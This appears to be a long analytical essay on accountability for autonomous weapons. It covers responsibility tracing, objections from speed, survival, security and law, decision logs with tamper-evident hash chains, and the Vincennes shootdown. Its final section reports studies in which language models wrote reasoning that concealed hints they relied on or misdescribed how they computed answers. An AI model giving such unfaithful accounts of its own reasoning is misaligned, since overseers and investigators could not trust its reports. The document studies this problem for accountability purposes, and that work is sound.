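The tracing condition starts from the case of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink and drive. Similarly, someone who could do nothing during the truck drone's last 20 seconds might be responsible because of a choice made months before. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do, including its possible effects, and that others may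 rightly hold that person to account for those effects.

The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. These critics describe a gap that arises when programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This could easily happen in the truck case. An engineer knows that a score of 0.82 is misleading where most trucks are civilian, but assumes that somebody will adjust for the district. The commander expects to answer for the strike, but has no way of knowing about the problem. With a perfect log, an investigator would find both of them, but neither would meet the condition.

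Traceability is therefore not enough for tracing, but records can help test for it. An investigator would want the commander's training record, the briefing before the mission and any written warning about the scores. A commander who received a clear warning was in a position to understand the risk. If nobody wrote one, the investigator can ask whose job it was. A signature on the warning would be weaker evidence, since people sign things they haven't understood.

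Some lawyers think existing procedures are enough, because a commander who follows NATO's targeting process will use the weapon only where it behaves as intended, and one who doesn't is plainly at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control a weapon from a distance, without approving each attack, but they doubt that commanders can do everything such a process would demand. They quote a list by the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, which includes judging whether the weapon can comply with the law in a particular battlespace, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A commander can be given this duty without having the knowledge to carry it out.

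The account does not specify how much understanding is enough. Nobody can explain all the weights in the truck classifier, so requiring that would rule out every neural network. It is more reasonable to require that the commander know how often the classifier is wrong in the places where it will fly, and which kinds of truck it tends to misclassify.

### Which kinds of opacity a log can reduce

In *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity: the hidden reasoning of a neural network, deliberate secrecy by companies or states, and the public's lack of technical skill. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described another obstacle, the "problem of many hands", in which so many people work on a system that outsiders can't tell whose contribution mattered. According to Elish, Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an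 example because the number of programmers and executives involved hid the responsibility of key individuals.

| Source of opacity | In the truck case | What a log could do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Nobody can say what in the image produced the label | Little directly, though it gives testers frames to experiment with |
| Secrecy | The military or the manufacturer withholds the files | Preserve the evidence, but not force anyone to release it |
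| Many contributors | Dozens of people chose the training pictures, the threshold, the district and the target | A great deal, if it links each decision to a name, a date and a software version |

The critics' claim is strongest for technical opacity. Secrecy is a different problem, which depends on who has a right to see the files. A manufacturer that treats its training data as a commercial secret can hinder an investigator even if the network is easy to understand.

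When many people contribute, the record may show only that each did something small and reasonable. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that accountability for groups of humans and AI agents is impossible under formally specified conditions. Such a proof covers only systems that meet its conditions, so anyone applying it to a particular drone programme would have to show that the programme meets them. A programme can also reduce the problem in advance by giving each important decision one owner, as IEEE's defence framework encourages.

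### Weapons that keep learning

Matthias expected that useful machines would have to learn during operation. More than 20 years later, most AI systems still learn from fixed data and then stop, according to *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026), a commentary by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security News Wire. Matthias's argument applies much more strongly to the exceptions, continual learning systems, which keep updating themselves after deployment.

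Areej's main concern is that certification shows only that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at one point in time. She imagines a weapon that adapts to battlefield data and then mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military target. The commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it could each say that the weapon they dealt with behaved differently. An enemy could also use camouflage or deception to distort what the weapon learns. Areej is warning about future weapons, and she states that the recent autonomous attacks in Ukraine did not involve such adaptation.

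Suppose the truck drone fleet retrains every night on the day's footage and treats its own labels as correct. Nobody inspects most of the wreckage, so a civilian truck that the classifier labelled military becomes a training example of a military truck. When reviewers approved the classifier, it labelled 4 per cent of civilian trucks as military. If each update multiplies that share by 1.03, it rises to 4.12 per cent after one night and about 9.7 per cent after 30. The December draft of the Geneva text called for a review of significant modifications, but no single night's update would clearly qualify.

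The log would also have to include the weights the drone was using that day. Rerunning the stored frame through the certified software might no longer reproduce the score of 0.82. If it returned 0.45, the investigator would need those weights to tell why the drone had attacked. Storing them need not take much space. A network with ten million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes a night. The programme should also keep the footage behind each update, so that investigators can find out when the classifier began to go wrong.

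Even here, the people who switched on nightly learning and decided how often to retest can answer for those choices. Areej calls for limits on where and when adaptive weapons may operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to deactivate or reassess a weapon when its behaviour changes. For the truck drone, the simplest safeguard would be to let the fleet collect data but install new weights only after testers had checked them on a fixed set of pictures. If the testers rejected any version that labelled more than 5 per cent of civilian trucks as military, they would stop the eighth update.

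## Objectors: fixed requirements cost too much in combat

An officer could agree that someone should be held accountable for the strike on the truck and still oppose requiring every weapon to carry a recorder and obey a stop command. In combat, an enemy will try to jam, capture or outpace whatever the rules require. Objectors cite speed, survival, security and law. Most of their objections concern stopping a weapon or waiting for a person's approval, so a ministry could accept nearly all of them and still fit recorders.

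### Speed

Suppose 40 attack drones approach a base at 50 metres per second, and its radar first detects them 5 kilometres away. The defenders have 100 seconds before the drones arrive. If one person must approve every shot and takes five seconds to do so, that person can approve 20 shots in that time. At least half the drones get through, even if every shot hits.

The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every interception in such an attack can lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. Armed forces accepted this reasoning long ago for missile defence. A briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that automatic air-defence systems react faster than a human operator and have been in use for over 20 years. Defence in Depth's *ai in defence of uncertainty* (2019) claims that even having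 a person monitor and intervene would make many defensive systems too slow to be effective. It also predicts that autonomy will gradually be introduced through defensive weapons, whatever governments say, because there is no firm definition of a defensive weapon.

This is a good argument against approving each shot, because waiting for approval delays every one. It is a weak argument against having a stop control, since a gun that fires unless someone stops it loses no time. The supervisor may be too slow to prevent one wrong shot but could still prevent the next, for example if the gun has started to track an airliner.

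The argument is also weaker for attack than for defence, because a slow decision in attack usually means a missed target, whereas a slow decision at the base means that the drones hit it. The operator could have taken another minute over the truck unless it was about to disappear. Armed forces do want speed in attack too. In *The Defence Investment Plan*, the UK government promises a "Digital Targeting Web", a network linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons, so that Britain can strike faster than its adversaries.

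David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission in 2014 that doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely distinguish civilians from fighters. He has since changed his mind, according to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?*, which relays an interview he gave to The Guardian. He now thinks the pace of war makes it inevitable that people will supervise from "on the loop" while software applies moral rules that people have designed, such as checks on whether a target is legitimate and whether civilians would die. If he is right, logs become more important, because nobody would have weighed those questions for the individual target and an investigator would need a record of how the software applied the rules.

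Logging itself adds almost no delay, because a gun can fire before its recorder has finished writing. If the base's system stored 200 bytes about each of the 40 drones ten times a second, including the drone's position, label and score, the log of the whole attack would take up 8 megabytes, about as much as two or three phone photos.

### Survival

Keeping a person in control can be deadly for Ukrainian drone crews. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief, and another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas. Evacuating a wounded soldier now takes 24 to 72 hours. Ukrainian front-line units operate at 50 to 60 per cent of authorised strength, and some at 30 per cent, so they can't easily replace the operators they lose.

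An operator who uses a direct radio link must stay within its range, and the antenna that sends the commands can give away the operator's position. A rule that someone must be able to stop the drone until impact may therefore keep that person within reach of enemy drones. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that governments have a duty to use technology that can take soldiers out of danger. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, raises serious legal and humanitarian concerns about these weapons but acknowledges their military appeal. A weapon without an operator needs no constant link, so it can work where the signal fails or where sending people would be too risky.

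Armies can often move operators out of danger and still keep them in control. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, eventually wants full drone autonomy, but his near-term goal is to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations. Long-distance control needs relays or network connections, which cost money and give the enemy more to jam. If the link fails, the drone can only follow the instructions it already has. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. The danger to crews is a good reason to let a drone keep flying without a link, but a much weaker reason to let it attack anything it finds.

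Ukraine's losses are a large part of the objectors' case, but Ukraine does not seem to consider binding rules too great a burden in combat. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, citing The Guardian's account of the November talks, lists Ukraine among the states that support a new protocol or are ready to support one. Supporting a protocol is not the same as supporting a stop command on every drone.

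The best argument against a fixed logging rule is that onboard recorders cost money, though they don't expose the operator to any extra danger. The Cipher Brief puts the cheapest one-way attack drones at $400 each and Ukraine's 2025 budget for such drones at $2.8 billion. At $400 each, that budget would buy 7 million drones. If a recorder tough enough to survive the explosion added $100 to each, the same budget would buy 5.6 million. An army short of soldiers would have reason to object to a rule that left it with 1.4 million fewer drones.

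In the truck case, the frame, label, score and approval passed through the operator's equipment before the drone began its final run. A recorder on the ground could store them, and it would cost less because the army could use it for hundreds of flights. It would miss whatever the drone did after losing its link, so a ministry might require ground recording for every drone and blast-proof onboard recorders only for drones that can choose targets without a link.

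### Security

An enemy who captures a recorder may learn how to defeat the weapon. The truck drone's log could reveal which vehicles it attacks, how high a score it needs to attack and which kinds of camouflage lower the score. Türkiye raised a related concern in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegation said that nobody should read the experts' report as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

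A remote stop command creates a different danger, because an enemy could jam it or send a false one. Attackers who could forge the command would stop the base's guns just as their 40 drones arrived.

Encryption deals with much of this. The drone can encrypt its log with a public key, a number that can scramble data but not unscramble it. The private key needed to unscramble the log stays at headquarters, so anyone who captures the drone's memory cannot read the log. The drone must still be able to use its own classifier, so a skilled captor might extract it, but that risk exists even without a recorder.

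Headquarters can similarly protect stop commands by signing each one with a private key. The weapon checks the signature with the matching public key, so an enemy who takes a weapon apart still can't forge a command. Each command also needs a number that the weapon will accept only once, or the enemy could record a genuine command and replay it later.

These protections, along with two simpler ones, have their own costs:

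| Measure | What it helps with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted log | A captor reading the recorder | If the military loses the private key, it loses the records; outside investigators need its cooperation |
| Delayed release | Outsiders learning tactics or software weaknesses while they still matter | The victim's family waits, and a fault that outsiders might have noticed can kill again |
| Signed stop command | Forged or replayed commands | The place that holds the signing key becomes a target; a signature doesn't prevent jamming |
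| Self-deactivation timer | A weapon that nobody can reach because of jamming | The weapon may shut down before reaching a lawful target |

If a military delays releasing the log, it could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the file soon after the strike. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the file, and changing even one character of the file would almost certainly change it. The family's lawyer could later use it to check that nobody had altered the file since, but not that the log was complete when the fingerprint was made.

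A timer has to be long enough for the mission. At 30 metres per second, a drone with a 15-minute timer can fly 27 kilometres, but a headwind of 10 metres per second cuts that to 18. To reach a target 20 kilometres away in that wind, planners would have to set a longer timer, which would also give a stray drone more time to do harm. Such a timer would not have helped the truck operator, who had only 20 seconds left to notice the mistake.

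A timer on the base's guns could be disastrous if it ran out during an attack. It would be safer for the crew to renew the automatic mode every hour, with a warning before it lapsed, although a crew under fire could still miss the warning. The objectors are right that one fixed stopping rule would not suit both weapons, since a false stop might waste a $400 drone but might leave the base undefended if it shut down the guns.

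Secrecy also hurts the military, because its own engineers need records to find out how an enemy is beating a weapon. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones accidentally struck an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Western officials described another theory, in which the drones were heading for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming confused them. A surviving log of the drones' positions and target matches could help engineers decide whether to fix the navigation, the targeting software or both.

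### Law

Several governments say that existing law is enough, but they mean different things by it.

**Russia** says existing international law fully applies to autonomous weapons and needs no modernisation or adaptation. Foreign ministry official Konstantin Vorontsov stated this position at the November review conference, Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* reports, though he listed ensuring human control among the subjects for further work. Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the ministry's diplomatic academy, told the newspaper that Moscow also fears restrictions meant for "killer robots" would apply to highly automated weapons already in service.

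**The United States** has preferred a non-binding text to a treaty. In December 2021 its delegation said such a text would do a great deal to clarify what international law requires and to promote standards of responsible behaviour (Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*). In November 2026 it wanted to give the experts five more years, but they received two (HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*).

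**Türkiye** was mainly concerned with how others might read the Geneva report. It said the report's references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has already authorised, including to protect itself and to navigate. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it specified that it would review weapons under its own obligations.

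**United Kingdom** defence minister Lord Minto warned in 2024 that states that ignore the law could use a definition of autonomous weapons to constrain states that obey it. Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* quotes him as saying that quickly agreeing an international instrument would be "a gift to our adversaries".

These arguments have some force against a treaty that limits what weapons may do, because Russia might sign it and ignore it while Britain complied and gave up a useful weapon. But a government can require decision logs without giving up any weapon. If it maintains that existing law is enough, it needs evidence that its forces followed that law, and logs can supply some. It therefore has a reason to require them at home even if it rejects a treaty.

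Türkiye interprets "control" much as the ICRC does, but its objection to sharing source code causes more difficulty. An investigator can read a log without the code, but needs the classifier to test how it responds to edited frames. A state could allow such tests on its own premises without handing anything over, but the investigator would have to trust that the state had supplied the right version of the classifier.

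### Britain reconsiders its rule

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times reported that British defence ministers were re-examining the principle that people should always choose a lethal weapon's targets. Some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain needed to be able to remove that person when required because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". In February, the government had begun reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence.

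Carns insisted that his view was consistent with existing policy, and the policy's wording partly supports him. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, so it already allows weapons to select targets. "Context-appropriate" could mean that a person chooses the area and type of target beforehand. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey told the newspaper that removing people from targeting decisions could put significant pressure on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and civilian protection.

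Britain has since changed governments, and the new one has "doubled down" on military AI, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). The formal rule has so far stayed in place. After the November conference, defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement, UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports. Britain also joined the consensus to prepare a new international instrument, which might become binding.

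If ministers make human involvement optional, records will matter more, because fewer people will be able to say why a weapon attacked. In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. The Defence Investment Plan lists a policy on the responsible use of AI as still to come, so the ministry could require a log in that policy.

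### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* describes a new way of buying weapons that brings operators together with entrepreneurs and moves decisions and money closer to front-line units.

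The Autonomous Warfare Command did not yet exist in early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial operating capability. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not provide it.

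Creating the command would not by itself change any rule on human control or logging, and Directive 3000.09 would apply to it. The risk is that reviewers would struggle to keep up if a front-line unit and a start-up changed the truck drone's classifier every week.

Senators proposed a new command for autonomous warfare while working on the 2027 defence bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. The Senate committee's draft of that bill also contains the logging requirement for autonomous weapons.

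## What a decision log can show about why a system acted

Engineers have recorded data for decades, but the Senate committee's draft also calls for a record of the logic behind a weapon's choice of targets. A neural network has no written rules to log, so it is unclear how much an investigator can learn from the data alone about why the system made a decision.

### What goes into the log

For each decision, a log needs:

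- the time, from clocks that agree across every device
- the sensor input, or at least its fingerprint, the short number that changes if anyone alters the file
- the versions of the model and of any data it relied on, such as maps or target lists
- the output and its confidence
- the settings, such as the score a target must reach before the software proposes it
- what the operator's screen displayed
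- every order and approval, with the identity of the person who gave it

For the truck, the log might look like this:

| Time | Device | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:41:02.10 | Drone | Saves frame 18,204 and its fingerprint; position and height |
| 10:41:02.16 | Drone | Classifier version 4.2; threshold 0.80; output "military", 0.82 |
| 10:41:02.50 | Ground station | Screen shows the frame with a box around the truck, "military" and 0.82 |
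| 10:41:09.30 | Ground station | Operator 27 approves an attack on this truck |
| 10:41:09.50 | Drone | Receives the approval; starts the final run at 600 metres |
| 10:41:29.47 | Drone | Sends its last frame; has received no abort command |
| 10:41:29.50 | Ground station | Signal ends |

An investigator could tell from this that the operator had the picture for 6.8 seconds before approving the attack, and that no abort command reached the drone. If the drone's clock had been one second slow, though, the log would show the drone receiving the approval at 10:41:08.50, before the operator gave it. It would look as if the drone had attacked without permission.

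The settings can help explain why a system acted. Suppose the threshold had been 0.85 until that morning, when an officer lowered it to 0.80 because the drones were finding too few targets. The classifier gave the truck 0.82, so the software would not have proposed it at the old threshold. An investigator can find this explanation without understanding the network's weights. The log does not explain why the classifier gave the truck that score.

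### Making alterations visible

The people who hold a log may have reasons to change it. Engineers can make changes detectable by linking the entries in a chain:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the function that calculates fingerprints. Each fingerprint depends on its entry and on the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes its fingerprint and every later one.

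To illustrate the effect, a toy version of H starts from 0 and, for each new entry, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. Someone could later change the score from 82 to 95 to make the software look more certain.

| Entry | Original value | Fingerprint | Altered value | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame number | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Score | 82 | 87 | 95 | 00 |
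| Approval | 1 | 10 | 1 | 01 |
| Seconds of final run | 20 | 90 | 20 | 27 |

The last two entries are untouched, but their fingerprints have changed. With this toy function, a forger could adjust another entry until the chain ended in 90 again. Real functions such as SHA-256 produce numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do that.

For a forger who controls the whole log, it is easier to recalculate every later fingerprint so that the altered chain is consistent. The protection therefore depends on someone outside the unit holding a copy of the final fingerprint. If a military prosecutor received "90" a minute after the strike and the log now ends in "27", the prosecutor can tell that it was altered.

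The chain can't show an event that nobody recorded. Suppose the operator pressed the abort button at 10:41:20, but jamming blocked the command and the ground station wasn't programmed to log button presses. The drone's entry, that it received no abort command, is true. Every fingerprint matches, yet the log makes it look as if the operator never tried to abort. A second recorder wired directly to the button would close this gap, but only if an engineer had anticipated it.

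### Replaying the decision

An investigator can rerun the decision with the stored frame and software. If the classifier returns 0.82 again, the log very probably holds the right frame and software version. Tests such as editing a dirt track out of the frame also require rerunning the decision.

Replay works well for a fixed classifier that judges one image at a time. It can fail in several other cases:

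- **The stored input is not what the network received.** Video compression discards detail, so the saved copy of the frame might score 0.79.
- **The system has a memory.** Suppose the drone reports the average of its last five frames, which scored 0.74, 0.79, 0.83, 0.86 and 0.88. The average is 0.82, but a replay of the last frame alone gives 0.88.
- **The system uses chance.** A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different recommendation.
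- **The hardware does the sums in a different order.** Computers round as they go. A machine that keeps eight digits works out 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 as 0 from left to right, but as 1 if it does the subtraction first.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, distinguish variability, which covers the effects of memory and chance, from instability, which is sensitivity to small changes in the input. Their example of instability is a light that turns green above 50 per cent and red below it, so that a tiny fluctuation can reverse the signal. The drone's threshold works the same way, because a rounding difference that moves a score from 0.8001 to 0.7999 can determine whether the operator sees the truck as a target.

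Designers can prevent most of these failures. They can make the drone save the exact image that entered the network, the preceding frames, and the starting number for any random choices. Where exact replay is impossible, the investigator can run the system a hundred times. If it recommends the strike in 70 of those runs, the investigator learns how likely it is to recommend the strike, but not what determined its recommendation on the day.

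### Storage, and drones that destroy their own records

An hour of compressed high-definition video at 5 megabits a second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card. Uncompressed, the same hour would take up about 670 gigabytes, at 30 frames a second and 6.2 megabytes a frame. The other fields add only 22 megabytes, at 200 bytes a frame.

A programme could use even less storage by keeping only the fingerprints of the frames, at 32 bytes each, or 3.5 megabytes an hour. But a fingerprint can only confirm that a copy of a frame is genuine, so someone must also have kept the copy. A sensible compromise is to store compressed video throughout and an exact picture whenever the software proposes a target.

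When a one-way attack drone explodes, its memory is destroyed, so investigators have only what it transmitted unless it carried an expensive blast-proof recorder. Sending one uncompressed frame over a 5-megabit-per-second link would take ten seconds, half the length of the final run. Many classifiers work on a smaller picture, however. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels takes two seconds to send, and the drone could send it while the operator was still deciding.

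If jamming cuts the link eight seconds before impact, the ground station never receives the last 240 frames, which cover the last 240 metres of flight and are the closest and clearest pictures of the truck. Its log would show that the link failed, but not whether the drone's software changed the label as the truck grew larger in the picture.

### The flight recorder and the ethical black box

Supporters of logging usually cite aviation as their model. Larger aircraft began to carry flight recorders in 1958. Early ones stored little more than the time, navigation data and the movement of the controls, while modern ones record more than 1,000 measurements. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed an equivalent for robots, the "ethical black box". They called it "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy a robot among people without one.

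The box records sensor data, the commands that move the robot and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. *Robot Accident Investigation*, a 2020 paper on the same proposal, adds sampled camera images and sound. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so a fault in the recorder can't affect the robot. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in their draft standard that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own log to answer "Why did you just do that?"

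The draft has some features that would suit a weapon. Each record stores the robot's clock as well as the recorder's, which would expose the one-second error in the truck case. The box must also hold the name and contact details of a responsible person. Other features would need tightening:

| Rule in the draft | Problem in the truck case |
|---|---|
| Images, commands and decisions are optional | A conforming record could hold little besides the time |
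| The robot's version number is optional | An investigator might not know which classifier to replay |
| New records overwrite the oldest | With room for 400 records, one per video frame, the box would hold 13 seconds |
| A non-cryptographic checksum protects each record | It catches accidental damage, but a forger can simply recalculate it |

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 paper that supports the idea, claims that such a box would let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". The claim concerns robots with an "ethical governor", a part of the software that checks planned actions against moral considerations, and it is plausible for a governor made of written rules. Suppose a rule forbids attacks when the drone detects civilians within 50 metres, and the log shows that the governor applied the rule with a count of zero. The investigator then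 knows exactly why the governor allowed the attack. But if a neural network did the counting and missed people in a truck, the governor's record can't explain why it missed them.

The higher investigator levels of IEEE 7001 require a system to record the reasons for its decisions, which means logging processes inside the control system. Winfield and colleagues note that a robot's ordinary software interface does not usually give access to these processes. The group that drafted the standard disagreed about whether a plain log is enough. An explanation is easier to use than a log, but the system generates it, so it can introduce new errors.

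### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter while fighting Iranian gunboats. The case is a good test of logging because the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft's movements second by second, and the recordings survived.

The first public account was wrong. At a Pentagon briefing that day, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft had been flying outside the commercial air corridor at about 450 knots (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The ship's report that evening was similar. A courier then took the tapes to a naval laboratory, where analysts compared them with the crew's statements. The results appear in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing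 of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

| | Ship's report after the attack | Ship's recorded data at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signals | Mode II, code 1100 (military); Mode III, code 6675 | Mode III, code 6760 only |

The tapes show beyond reasonable dispute that the airliner was inside its corridor, about three nautical miles from the centre line, and never descended before the missiles hit. A nearby American frigate, the Sides, had no tapes of its own, but its crew also remembered a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal. Even the radio warnings from the Vincennes matched the tapes, addressing an aircraft at 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

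The recordings could also explain some of the errors. One supervisor kept thinking of the figure of 7,800 feet. The analysts found that the airliner had been at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

The military identification signal was harder to explain. The tapes recorded which buttons some of the crew pressed, and from these analysts worked out that the sailor responsible for identification had selected the airliner at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. His equipment didn't follow the aircraft automatically, so it kept monitoring Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the signal, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The inquiry presented this source as a possibility, though the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The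 Fog of War* states it as fact.

But the investigators never satisfactorily explained the most important error. In the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator announced that the aircraft was descending, though his own display should have shown it climbing. The inquiry offered two possible explanations. He might have read out the shrinking distance and been misheard, or confused distance with altitude himself. Or he might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which medical officers sent to Bahrain by the navy called "scenario fulfillment". The medical officers arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and the inquiry listed their idea among its opinions rather than its findings of fact.

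Analysts also could not extract the data from the display system, so they could not determine what the captain and his two senior advisers had done at their consoles. The large screens in front of the three men could not show live altitude. A complete record of the displays would have shown which aircraft's details each man had called up, but not what he noticed or believed.

The officers who reviewed the same evidence disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one piece of information would have settled the issue. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, believed that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. They disagreed about what would have happened if the captain had heard something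 else, and a recording can't show that.

I think the case supports a fairly strong claim for logging but only a weak one for explanation. Investigators used the tapes to correct the facts and trace one mistake to a probable mechanism, but they had to guess what a sailor was thinking. Without the tapes, the navy might still believe that the airliner dived at the ship.

The comparison with AI has limits, because people, not Aegis, identified the type of aircraft. A classifier is in one respect easier to investigate than a crew, because an investigator can recreate the situation, change one detail and see whether the classifier makes the same decision.

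### Explaining a classifier's output

Changing one detail at a time is also the basis of several explanation methods. In the simplest, a tester covers part of the picture and measures the fall in the score. Suppose the truck scores 0.82. Hiding its canvas cover lowers the score to 0.80, and hiding the armoured vehicle in front instead lowers it to 0.79, so neither seems important. But hiding both lowers it to 0.35. Either cue was enough to keep the score high, so a tester who hid only one at a time would wrongly dismiss both. Covering part of an image also produces a picture unlike anything in the training set, so the grey patch itself may cause some of the fall.

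A quicker method colours the parts of the image to which the score is most sensitive. These heat maps look convincing but can mislead. In a 2018 test, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some popular methods still produced almost the same map, because they were tracing the outlines of objects in the picture and revealed little about the network. On the truck, such a map would highlight the canvas and the wheels whatever the classifier had used.

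DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In a retrospective, its former manager, David Gunning, and his colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. For the truck, this suggests that an explanation would help the investigator, who has an unusual error to examine and plenty of time, more than the operator, who has seven seconds and can't know in advance that the software is wrong this time.

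### When the system writes out its reasons

Language models seem to offer a way round this, because they can write out their reasoning step by step, in what is known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The truck's classifier produces no such text, but targeting software at a headquarters might use a language model to combine reports and write, "Recommend strike. The vehicle followed an armoured column for two kilometres." This would be easy to log, and it reads like the reason investigators want.

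Researchers call such text faithful if it correctly describes the main causes of the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that it often isn't faithful. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers slipped the answer into a question as a hint. The models usually gave that answer and wrote a justification for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

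In another experiment, researchers examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used a kind of look-up that combined "something near 36" with "something near 60", alongside features that did the addition. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which is correct arithmetic but not how it had done the sum.

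There are reasons not to take this too far. The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. Other work finds that the text sometimes does real work:

- *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interfered with a model's internal processing during arithmetic. In larger models, the written steps helped to cause the answer. Smaller models lacked this link.
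- *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. But it also cites tests that found larger models less faithful, and others in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.
- *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether the rest of the answer follows them, and links the result to the difficulty of the task.

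Studies conflict on whether larger models explain their reasoning more faithfully, so it is risky to assume that they do. *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. A defence ministry therefore could not certify a model as faithful on arithmetic and then rely on its explanation of a judgement about a truck.

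Reading the text more closely doesn't show why the system acted either. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the concepts active inside a model when it reasoned in writing with those active when it answered directly. Finding the same concepts in both cases didn't show that they drove the answer, so the researchers switched the shared concepts off and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

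Many engineers seem to skip this kind of check. Barez and colleagues used an AI model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. It classed 217 as relying on the text to show how a system really works, including 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems. That last sample is small and the sorting may contain errors, but the result suggests that a supplier could in good faith offer a defence ministry a "reasoning log" that nobody had tested.

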